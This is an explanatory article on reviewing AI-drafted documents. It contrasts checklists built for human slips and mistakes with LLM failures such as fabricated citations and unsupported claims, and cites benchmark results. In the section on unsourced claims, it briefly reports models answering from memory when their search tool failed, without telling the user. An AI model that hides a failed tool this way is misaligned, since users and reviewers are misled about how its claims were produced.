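# Reviewing AI-Written Drafts: Where Checklists Built for Human Errors Fall Short, and Which Checks Would Work

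## What do ordinary review checklists check?

A review checklist lists what someone should confirm before a document goes out, such as that the totals add up, every required section is there, and the tables match the text. Auditors, government analysts and hospital staff all use them, and most of the lists date from when people wrote every draft. Many drafts now come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, often with search and other tools attached. An LLM can produce a report that has correct arithmetic and all the right headings but cites a study that doesn't exist in a footnote. Whether an older checklist would catch that footnote depends on which errors its makers had in mind, and the best guide to those is research on human error.

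### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The standard account of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. His 1990 definition, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, says an error occurs when a planned series of thoughts or actions fails to achieve its intended result for reasons other than chance. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of the book *The Human Contribution*, Reason separates errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself. Slips and lapses are the first kind, in which people know what they are supposed to do but fail to do it. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, which is a failure of memory. Mistakes are the second kind, in which people do what they intended but the plan is wrong. Examples are a physician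 who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a kidney patient and a junior doctor who never learned that kidney patients need an adjustment.

Safety engineers also divide errors into omissions and commissions. An October 1980 draft handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, defines an error of omission as failing to perform a task or a step of it, and an error of commission as performing it incorrectly. Adding a step that should not be there also counts as an error of commission in the handbook.

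Reviewers can use the distinction between omission and commission more easily than the one between slips and mistakes. Omission and commission describe the result, so they apply to any draft, whoever or whatever produced it. Telling a slip from a mistake requires knowing what the writer intended, which a finished page seldom shows. If a report gives 1987 where the source has 1978, the writer may have mistyped the year or may have believed it was correct. Raymond Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, makes the same complaint about spreadsheets. He argues that the distinction suits researchers who watch people work, but that someone would have to show that reviewers can apply it reliably to the finished file.

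Reason also claims that errors are not random but recur in the same places, which makes checklists possible. In an experiment that Tim Albert summarised in a 2002 journal digest, 95 people rated 15 things a person might forget while photocopying. The most common was leaving the last original in the machine, as Reason had predicted from the features of that step. A note on the lid will help if people reliably forget the last original.

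A checklist is therefore mostly a remedy for slips and lapses, and safety bodies describe it that way. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* presents checklists as a way to manage errors from slips or omissions. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore energy regulator, lists checklists and independent checking of finished work in its *Human factors* guidance among the remedies for slips and lapses, such as copying 0.13 as 0.31. For mistakes, it recommends training, closer supervision, and a team whose members feel able to challenge each other. Mistakes are also harder to find. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason as saying that they can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may still argue about them once they are found.

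### What is on the lists

Financial checklists show most clearly how checklist items match the errors people make. Several items in Audit New Zealand's *financial statements checklist* do little more than compare one number with another. Total comprehensive income in the statement of changes in equity must agree with the statement of comprehensive income. Depreciation in the reconciliation note must agree with the note on property, plant and equipment, and net cash must agree with the statement of financial position. These checks can catch cases where someone updated one table but forgot to update the matching one. Auditors also use recalculation, which SuperfastCPA's *AUD CPA Exam* guide for trainee accountants describes as the auditor independently performing the company's calculations.

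Other items on such lists check for omissions. Audit New Zealand wants the notes to contain a statement of compliance with the relevant reporting framework, which a reviewer can check by looking for it. In 2007, the US Government Accountability Office issued two federal checklists for documenting that financial statements conform to accepted accounting principles, one of them devoted to reporting and disclosure. Checking for omissions works for prose too. *Individuals vs. BARD*, a paper on an online reasoning tool, describes good checklists as short reminders of the important things people most often forget. In reasoning, those include stating the competing hypotheses and noting the key assumptions. The tool's developers built their own reminders into a report template, with tips for each section.

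A few checklist items do cover mistakes that could come from not knowing a rule. Audit New Zealand, for example, tells preparers not to present loan repayments and new loans as one net figure. But these items cover only the misunderstandings that the checklist's makers thought of.

How well does this kind of reviewing work? Spreadsheet researchers have the most useful numbers, because a spreadsheet error can be planted and then counted. Panko and Richard Halverson proposed three types in 1996, which Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, restates. Mechanical errors are mistyped numbers, formulas pointing at the wrong cell, and similar slips. Logic errors are wrong formulas, either because the builder chose the wrong method or because the builder expressed the right one badly. Omissions are things that should be in the model and are not. In *Thinking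 is Bad*, Panko gives rough detection rates for a slightly revised version of the scheme:

- 85% to 99% for slips and lapses
- 40% to 60% for wrong formulas
- about zero for errors in the overall model, which include omissions

The figures pool various development and testing studies, so the order matters more than the exact percentages.

An older study explains part of that order. In 1984 C. M. Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems and, by Panko's account, recorded 327 errors. Six in ten were errors of execution, such as a botched calculation, and the students caught 83% of those unprompted. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the errors, but the students caught none of them, so skipped steps were 29% of what remained at the end. This complicates Reason's statement that omission is the most frequent type of error. It was rare in Allwood's data if one counts errors made, and common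 if one counts errors left for somebody else to find. A reviewer only ever meets the leftovers, which is a decent argument for completeness items. (Execution errors were also 29% of the leftovers, so re-adding the columns still pays.)

The broadest of these guides is *The AQuA Book* (2025), in which the UK's Government Analysis Function sets out how officials should assure the quality of analysis. The previous edition, from 2015, followed Sir Nicholas Macpherson's review of how departments checked their models. The guide's central distinction is between verification, which means checking that the analysis is free of error and meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that it suits its intended use. A traffic forecast with correct formulas could pass verification but fail validation if the minister needed to know about buses. Reviewers who ask whether the plan was right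 can catch mistakes in the plan as well as errors in arithmetic. The guide also calls for checking data for internal consistency, outliers and unexpected distributions.

### Internal checks and source checks

Sorting these items by the human error they address is useful for designing a checklist. A cruder sorting, by what the reviewer has to open to complete each item, works better for judging whether a checklist will catch an invented study.

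A reviewer can do an internal check from the draft alone. A source check requires opening something outside the draft, such as the cited study, court judgment or dataset. With an internal check, the reviewer can confirm that a claim has a citation and that the citation matches an entry in the reference list. The reviewer needs a source check to find out whether the cited work exists and whether its relevant passage supports the claim.

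| Item | From | What the reviewer opens | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total comprehensive income agrees across two statements | Audit New Zealand | The draft | Internal |
| Notes contain a statement of compliance | Audit New Zealand | The draft | Internal |
| Accounting policies match the previous period's | Audit New Zealand | Last period's statements | Source |
| Formulas point to the right cells | Panko | The spreadsheet | Internal |
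| The model includes everything required | Panko | The written requirements | Source |
| Figures are consistent and free of odd outliers | Government Analysis Function | The figures themselves | Internal |
| Results reconcile with independent sources | Government Analysis Function | Those sources | Source |

A reviewer can find a missing section using only the draft and a list of required sections, but needs the cited study to notice that the writer left out its one awkward result. The omissions Panko describes are of this harder kind. The model leaves out something in the requirements, and Panko thinks a reviewer is unlikely to notice by looking at the spreadsheet.

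Reviewers could answer some items with or without doing the check. The Mississippi Department of Finance and Administration's *GAAP Packet Checklist* (2011) gives state accountants boxes for yes, no and not applicable. One item covers whether totals agree, which is arithmetic. Another covers whether someone has evaluated how likely the state is to collect the money it is owed. Answering that honestly requires looking at the debts, but an accountant in a hurry could tick a box without doing so.

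Internal checks test whether the parts of a draft agree with each other, but the parts can agree and all be wrong. If an analyst copies 0.13 as 0.31 at the start and calculates everything else correctly from it, every total will reconcile. People make this kind of error without AI. In one collection of spreadsheets that Panko describes, 82 people each built a projected income statement from a written brief. Lapses of memory made up 22% of all the errors, more than slips did, and many of them occurred when people read the labour and material costs in the brief. Comparing the spreadsheet with the brief would reveal such an error quickly, whereas re-adding the totals would not. Panko therefore advises people hunting for errors to examine the requirements and the design as well, because looking only at the spreadsheet is likely to miss many or even most errors.

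### What reviewers take for granted

Internal checks take little time, so a reviewer with forty pages to read in an afternoon will rely on them. This is reasonable only under certain assumptions, which reviewers rarely write down.

One assumption behind ordinary checklists is that the writer has read the sources. If so, the likely citation errors are a wrong year or a missing co-author, which do limited harm. The division of labour in *The AQuA Book* rests on a similar assumption. The Government Analysis Function gives the analyst primary responsibility for verification and validation, and an independent assurer then reviews those checks and adds any others that seem appropriate. This is a sensible use of the assurer's time when the analyst handled the data and logged the source of each assumption. When a person pastes in text written by an LLM, nobody may have opened the cited work, and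 there may be no earlier checks to review.

Reviewers also assume that errors leave visible traces, which is only partly true of human errors. A formula that points at the wrong cell can be found in the file, but Panko notes that errors of planning and memory probably leave little or no trace there. In proofreading, according to figures in Panko's *Thinking is Bad*, people catch roughly 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". A made-up reference in perfect format also looks legitimate, so it may also be harder to catch.

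The last assumption is that careful prose signals careful work. Clean references and tidy paragraphs take a human writer effort, and a writer who took care with the commas probably took some care with the facts. Polish was always weak evidence, though, and can mislead reviewers even about human work. The connection is weaker still for an LLM, which produces fluent, well-formatted text by default, whether or not its claims are supported.

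Some older review methods consist almost entirely of checking sources. *AS 1105*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, covers audit evidence and includes a section on what to do when its reliability is in doubt. In October 2025, PCAOB staff added examples of how to evaluate external information that a company provides in electronic form, which is close to checking whether a cited document is genuine. Besides its disclosure checklists, GAO has reviewers trace its draft reports to the evidence sentence by sentence. The line in *The AQuA Book* about reconciling results with independent sources is also a source check.

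Inherited checklists therefore differ in what they check. A team that took over only the cross-footing and the list of required headings has internal checks, while a team that took over an auditor's evidence procedures has always had source checks, so the complaint that its checklist was built for human errors may not apply. *The AQuA Book*, from the Government Analysis Function, falls between these two cases. Its 2025 edition added guidance on AI, but treats AI as a black-box model inside an analysis, to be tested against known answers and monitored for drift. It gives no procedure for checking AI-drafted prose or the references in it. An assurer who receives an AI-written evidence summary may open the sources, but the book leaves that decision to the assurer's judgment.

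## How do AI drafts go wrong, and how often?

The risk an assurer takes by not opening the sources depends on which errors LLMs make and how often. The six kinds that matter most to a reviewer appear below, roughly from easiest to hardest to detect.

### Six kinds of failure

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the example of *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief that contained cases ChatGPT had made up. An LLM writing from memory predicts likely text and cannot look references up. References follow such regular patterns that it can easily produce a convincing one, with a surname from the right field and a title built from the field's usual phrases. Search lets a model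 copy details from the pages it finds, but models with search still give some web addresses that never existed. Rao and colleagues suspect that models blend the addresses of several real pages, though they could not look inside the systems to check.

A corrupted citation mixes real and false details. A draft might give a paper's correct title and journal but the wrong authors, or link to a different paper from the one it names. A model working from memory may reproduce an often-repeated title correctly and fill in the rest with plausible guesses. A model using search can combine details from two neighbouring results. Corrupted citations are harder to catch than entirely invented ones because a reviewer who searches for the title will find a real paper and may stop there.

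An AI draft may put words in quotation marks that do not appear in the source, either by altering a real quotation or by inventing one. Rao and colleagues mention that Perplexity AI, an AI search service, fabricated reviews and attributed them to named doctors, but they did not measure how common invented quotations are. A model working from memory can seldom reproduce the exact wording of a passage unless it is famous, so it may write a sentence that merely fits the author's views. A model that has run a search may put quotation marks around its own summary of a page.

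A misstated source is a real source cited for something it does not support. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing LLMs, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation details were correct, but SimpleQA's makers had required answers that should not change over time. Fan and colleagues suggest that such errors reflect what is available online. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, while only the full text contains its details, so the title appears far more often than the findings in a model's web training data. Search only partly solves this because many papers are PDFs, which the tested models could not open directly from search results.

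An unsourced claim is a factual statement for which the draft gives no evidence, such as "most hospitals now use AI to write up consultations" with no reference. A reviewer can see that the citation is missing but has no source to check, so must search for evidence from scratch. LLMs easily produce such claims from memory, since nothing in the process requires a source. Even when a model has a search tool, the tool can fail and the model can answer from memory without telling the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a test in which models were given a task that would normally need search but no working search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

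An omission is something the draft leaves out but should contain, given its sources or purpose. A summary of a drug trial might report that patients improved but not that a fifth of them dropped out, and every sentence in it could still be true and correctly cited. A model writing from memory cannot include studies published after its training. A model with search may fail to retrieve a study that conflicts with the draft's conclusions, or may drop it when condensing forty pages into one. Tests that check citations cannot measure omissions because they cover only what the model wrote.

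Obscure subjects make errors more likely. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about little-known artworks and papers, and about others that the researchers had invented. The models declined to answer more often when the subject was invented, and did worse on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues think this is because the training data contains nothing about an invented paper but a little about an obscure one, enough to give a guess some chance of being right.

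When someone asks a model to revise a draft, errors from the earlier version may also remain. In Fan and colleagues' three-turn conversations, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer turned up again later.

### References written from memory

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) measured how often models make up references when they write without search. Naser asked ten commercially available LLMs for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. About 42% had no confirmed match.

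The rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini's rate was far lower than GPT-4o-mini's 45.3%, but Haiku 4.5's was higher than Haiku 3.5's 48.8%.

How often the models went wrong also depended on what they were asked to find. All ten did worse when Naser asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The overall rates for these requests were 74.1% and 55.0%. Both are above the audit's 42% average, so they must come from only part of the data, and the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. According to Naser, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o made up a smaller share of its references on a familiar topic, with 6% for major depression compared with 28% to 29% for less familiar mental disorders.

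Naser's matching rule can pass corrupted citations and reject real works. Each citation was scored out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and needed 80 to count as confirmed. A citation with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors therefore passes. Naser also had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of the citations that the audit had classed as hallucinated (the field's word for plausible but false or unsupported output), and 8 of them existed. Of 75 near-matches, which scored from 65 to 79 and which the main rates also don't count as confirmed, 71 were real. The true rate of outright fabrication is therefore probably somewhat lower than 42%.

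Naser also asked the models the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that requesting citations induces the fabrication. That is true, but a team that stops asking for references will get unsourced claims instead of fabricated citations.

### Reports written with search

Search reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. Rao and colleagues checked links from ten search-equipped systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They class such links as invented, though a real page that nobody archived would look the same. By this measure, deep research agents, which run many searches and write long cited reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that made a single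 search. The type of system didn't determine the rate on its own, since Google's agent had a rate of 13.3% and OpenAI's had 3.5%.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, went further and tested whether the linked pages support the claims. They used 14 LLMs and 130 research questions, and had each model search the web and write a report with citations. A program then paired each sentence with its citation. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Each pair went through three yes-or-no tests:

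- Link Works: does the address return a readable page?
- Relevant Content: is the page on the same topic as the claim?
- Fact Check: does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the claim?

An LLM judged the last two. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand to calibrate the fact check.

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
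| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
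| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed the fact check. A reviewer who checks only that each link opens a page on the right subject would accept many claims that the pages do not support. The three open models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions.

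Reports failed a fact check more often when models were allowed more searches. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 for two models. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the fact check fell from 79% at 2 calls to 46% at 10 and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% at 2 calls to 58% at 150. Pass rates for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, in which a model combining many pages attributes one page's facts to another. Their experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation, that reports based on two calls make fewer and easier claims.

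The exact percentages warrant caution, partly because the judge is itself an LLM and may be biased. The judge also had to fail a claim if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was uncertain, so a 48% pass rate does not mean that 52% of the claims were false. The pairing of sentences with citations is also strict, so a sentence that takes half its content from one source and half from another can fail against both.

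Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the relevance test. They don't say whether the fact check used the same shortened text. If it did, a claim supported only on page ten of a report would have counted as unsupported.

The study may also be smaller than it looks, with each model answering only 30 questions instead of 130. Its success rates (the share of questions that led to a report with valid citations) are all multiples of one-thirtieth, and some, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions.

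Fan and colleagues' results suggest that shortened pages are not the main explanation for the low scores. Their HalluHard test has models answer difficult questions with citations, and its judge can fetch full texts, including PDFs, and pick out the relevant passages. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 93%. These are the failure rates for claims in answers to research questions:

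| Model | Bad reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references but a much smaller share of the unsupported content. The rates with search are not far from those of Onweller and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.2 failed their fact check 41% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 23%. The questions and settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but Claude did much better in both tests. The models' choice of sources may explain part of the gap. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often cited research papers, whose details are harder to get at.

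### Why the same models score higher elsewhere

Some of these models look far more reliable on other tests. AIgazine's summary of OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. How can a model be wrong in under 1% of its claims but fail two-fifths of its fact checks?

OpenAI had an AI grader with web access look for incorrect claims, whereas Onweller and colleagues checked whether the cited page supports each claim. If a draft gives the correct population of Lagos but cites a page about the city's buses, the claim would pass OpenAI's test because it is true, but fail the other because the page doesn't support it. That failure matters to a reviewer who has to show where the figure came from, but not to a reader who only wants the population.

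The studies also used different kinds of questions. OpenAI used prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Onweller and colleagues chose research questions that require combining several sources. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with search reaches 95% on SimpleQA, where each question has one short answer, and that the GPT-5 family has an error rate of about 1% on LongFact even without search, because LongFact covers topics that the web documents well. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on the search portion of Google's FACTS benchmark, which tests whether a model finds accurate information. The closely related Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 48.5% of Onweller and colleagues' fact checks.

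The low scores are a better guide to how many citations will fail a source check, while the high scores better indicate how many plainly false statements a draft on a familiar subject will contain.

### Models released since mid-2026

All the models in those citation tests came out before mid-2026. Developers have reported improvements since then, but mostly on other measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the launch page later showed 2% and 9.4% before returning to the original figures. Astra's rate is clearly lower in both versions, but it is hard to tell what the rate measures. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card contains barely any details about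 the test and omits even the number of questions.

OpenAI also tested Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and Astra again made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI warns against treating these results as typical, because it chose conversations that were especially prone to error. Anthropic is less specific about its progress, describing hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

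*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test by Artificial Analysis from October 2026, compares newer models from several companies on factual recall. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it is not the share of all answers that were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, which means that when it did not give the right answer, it nearly always declined or answered in part.

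The model that answered the most questions correctly on this test did not make the fewest false statements. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right but had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of all questions wrong. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, got about 59% right and about 5% wrong. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had a similar profile to Fable 5.1, ranking first for recall but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on its release. A team that mainly wants to keep false statements out of its drafts might reasonably prefer Carbon.

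None of these newer figures measures how often a model's citations support its claims. Current models may well score above the earlier range of 39% to 77%, given the progress on other tests. But newer models did not reliably beat older ones in Onweller and colleagues' fact check, where GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

### Are arithmetic slips still common?

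Arithmetic slips are among the errors that older checklists catch best, but the strongest current models probably rarely make them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and Astra has helped to solve open problems in mathematics. A model this capable should rarely add up a column wrongly, but the score doesn't measure how often wrong totals appear in long reports.

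These models still struggle with professional work that involves numbers. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark gives AI agents 50 tax assignments that require them to investigate client records and spot issues the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached the 95% threshold on the grading criteria in only 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 4.8%. The scores do not separate wrong sums from missed issues, so it is unclear how much of the failure is arithmetic. A reviewer of an AI-drafted tax memo should therefore still re-add the totals, which takes a few minutes, but should expect to spend longer checking the client's records for issues the memo left out.

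## Do human writers make the same errors?

A human tax adviser can also overlook an issue in a client's records, and researchers were counting misquoted sources in medical journals decades before ChatGPT. If people and LLMs make the same errors, a checklist that misses them in AI drafts probably missed them in human drafts too. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI errors differ in kind from human ones and that catching them will take new systems.

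### Are AI errors a different kind of error?

Schneier and Sanders describe human errors as fairly predictable. Errors come at the edges of what a person knows, so they cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong, for example, will probably get others wrong. People make more errors when they are tired or distracted. They also tend to admit ignorance, so someone who can't do calculus is likely to answer "I don't know". Some safeguards rely on these patterns. Casinos, for instance, rotate dealers because dealers make mistakes after too long at one task.

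On this account, LLM errors have none of these features. They are scattered across subjects, and the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Schneier and Sanders therefore want new safeguards, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a person would not tolerate.

Schneier and Sanders concede several similarities between LLM and human errors. Rewording a question can change an LLM's answer, but it also changes how people answer opinion polls. LLMs favour familiar names, much as people favour whatever comes to mind first, and some LLMs lose track of the middle of a long document. Schneier and Sanders also expect some existing safeguards, including double-checking, to help with AI errors.

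Later evidence goes against them on clustering, because these errors do gather where the model knows less. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental disorders and looked up all 176 references. The model invented more references for the less familiar disorders, and sometimes more for narrower requests. For binge eating disorder, it invented 17% of the references in a general overview and 46% in a review of digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, the rate was slightly lower in the narrower review, but the numbers were small.

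But models can fail on questions that people find easy. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on French trivia. The people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. The models scored close to random guessing on topics they didn't know, even on the beginner questions. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models kept missing words that people find easy, such as "papa" and "data". A reviewer who checks only the claims that look difficult may therefore miss some errors.

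The errors can also resemble human ones in form. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They searched for short computer programs that would reproduce the wrong answers from people and from models, and found them for about half. Both groups tended to settle on a rule that was too simple or explained only some of the examples.

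Schneier and Sanders have a stronger point about fatigue, since a tired person may make several errors in one sitting. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together, and found none when the model's answers were drawn independently. Groups did appear when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The paragraphs of a report also share a prompt, so their errors might cluster too, although Ali did not test reports. The result doesn't contradict Linardon and colleagues, because Ali's test would not detect a topic on which a model is equally weak in every run.

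The claim about admitted ignorance now holds for some models and not others. In the Artificial Analysis test, Gemini 4 Argon rarely gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. But in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models were poor at rating the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. They could identify the very hardest, but their ratings of the rest had little relation to their success. Human admissions of ignorance are also less useful to a reviewer than they might seem, since an author who is unsure what a source says seldom says so in the footnote.

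Asking repeatedly works very well for references. In Naser's audit, the share of real references rose from 28.6% to 88.9% among those the same model repeated in another run, and from 16.5% to 95.6% among those at least three models gave. It worked badly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. The likely reason for the difference is that a reference can be invented in endless ways, so two models seldom invent the same one, while all of them can pick up the same popular misconception.

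### Misstated sources

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how human writers misstate their sources, which they call quotation errors. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that compared 32,074 claims in medical publications with the sources cited for them. They estimate that 16.9% of such claims are wrong in some way and 8.0% are seriously wrong. In one serious error, a publication stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a minor one, a publication reported "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

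The claims date from 1984 to 2022, so LLMs could have played almost no part in them. Error rates did not improve over that period. Journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) had somewhat lower error rates, but the link was weak.

Many of these human errors look just like the AI ones. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, describes an article that reported no association between blood retinol and cancer, although its source had studied only breast cancer. Another article cited a study of lead-poisoned rats for a claim about human kidneys that the study contradicted. The false statement about SimpleQA that Fan and colleagues caught closely resembles Mogull's examples.

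Citing sources without reading them may also cause errors in both human and AI drafts. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, mentions an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers without consulting the original. Reviewers who assumed that a human writer had read the sources were therefore sometimes wrong.

It is tempting to set the human 16.9% beside the 23% to 61% of claims that failed the fact check of Onweller and colleagues for frontier models. But the two rates measure different things:

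- **The text.** Most of the human studies examined published articles, which co-authors, editors and referees had already read. Onweller and colleagues tested unedited drafts.
- **The count.** In the human studies, raters checked claims to which an author had attached a reference. The AI test also counted nearby uncited sentences.
- **The judge.** People judged the human claims, while a strict LLM judged the AI ones.
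- **Second-hand sources.** Many of the human studies count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper. A web page that repeats a fact second-hand can pass the AI test.

The last difference makes people look worse, while the others probably make the models look worse. The human rate also depends heavily on how researchers count. In 22 studies, which reported only how many references they had checked, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of claims because authors often cite one reference for several claims. The average error rate was 12.7% in those studies and 21.5% in the rest. They also calculate that a new study of human authors could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, which overlaps with much of the AI range.

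A fair test would have people and models write about the same questions and have the same raters check both. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) comes close, although it measures attitude instead of accuracy. Six LLMs wrote replacements for citation sentences in human-written papers. Of the original sentences, 21% cited a work as support, 19% cited it as a contrast, and the rest only mentioned it. GPT-5.1 cited works as support 41% of the time, and four of the other five models also exceeded the human figure. When the original sentence drew a contrast, the models kept it only 35% to 51% of the time. A reviewer of an AI-drafted literature review should therefore be a little suspicious if all the sources agree.

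### Fabricated citations

People also invented references before LLMs existed. Mogull quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warning that the sources cited in medical writing are "occasionally even imaginary". The rate of invented references has changed since then, but his remark doesn't indicate what it was.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). The papers came from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review). The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, cleaned up the unmatched references and tried again, then looked for the rest on Google Scholar.

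Some references still had no match, but they weren't necessarily fake; they might have been badly formatted or come from a journal that no database covers. So Zhao and colleagues used the years before LLMs as a baseline. The unmatched share held roughly steady until late 2022 and then climbed, most steeply from mid-2024. They attribute the excess over the baseline to LLMs. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

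This method cannot identify which references are fake, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. The link with LLMs is still fairly convincing, because the excess was larger in subfields and papers whose wording suggested more AI use. The estimate leaves out corrupted citations with real titles, because the researchers matched only titles.

Most of these references got through review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass arXiv's moderation, which does not set out to audit reference lists. They also tracked down the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated citations were still there.

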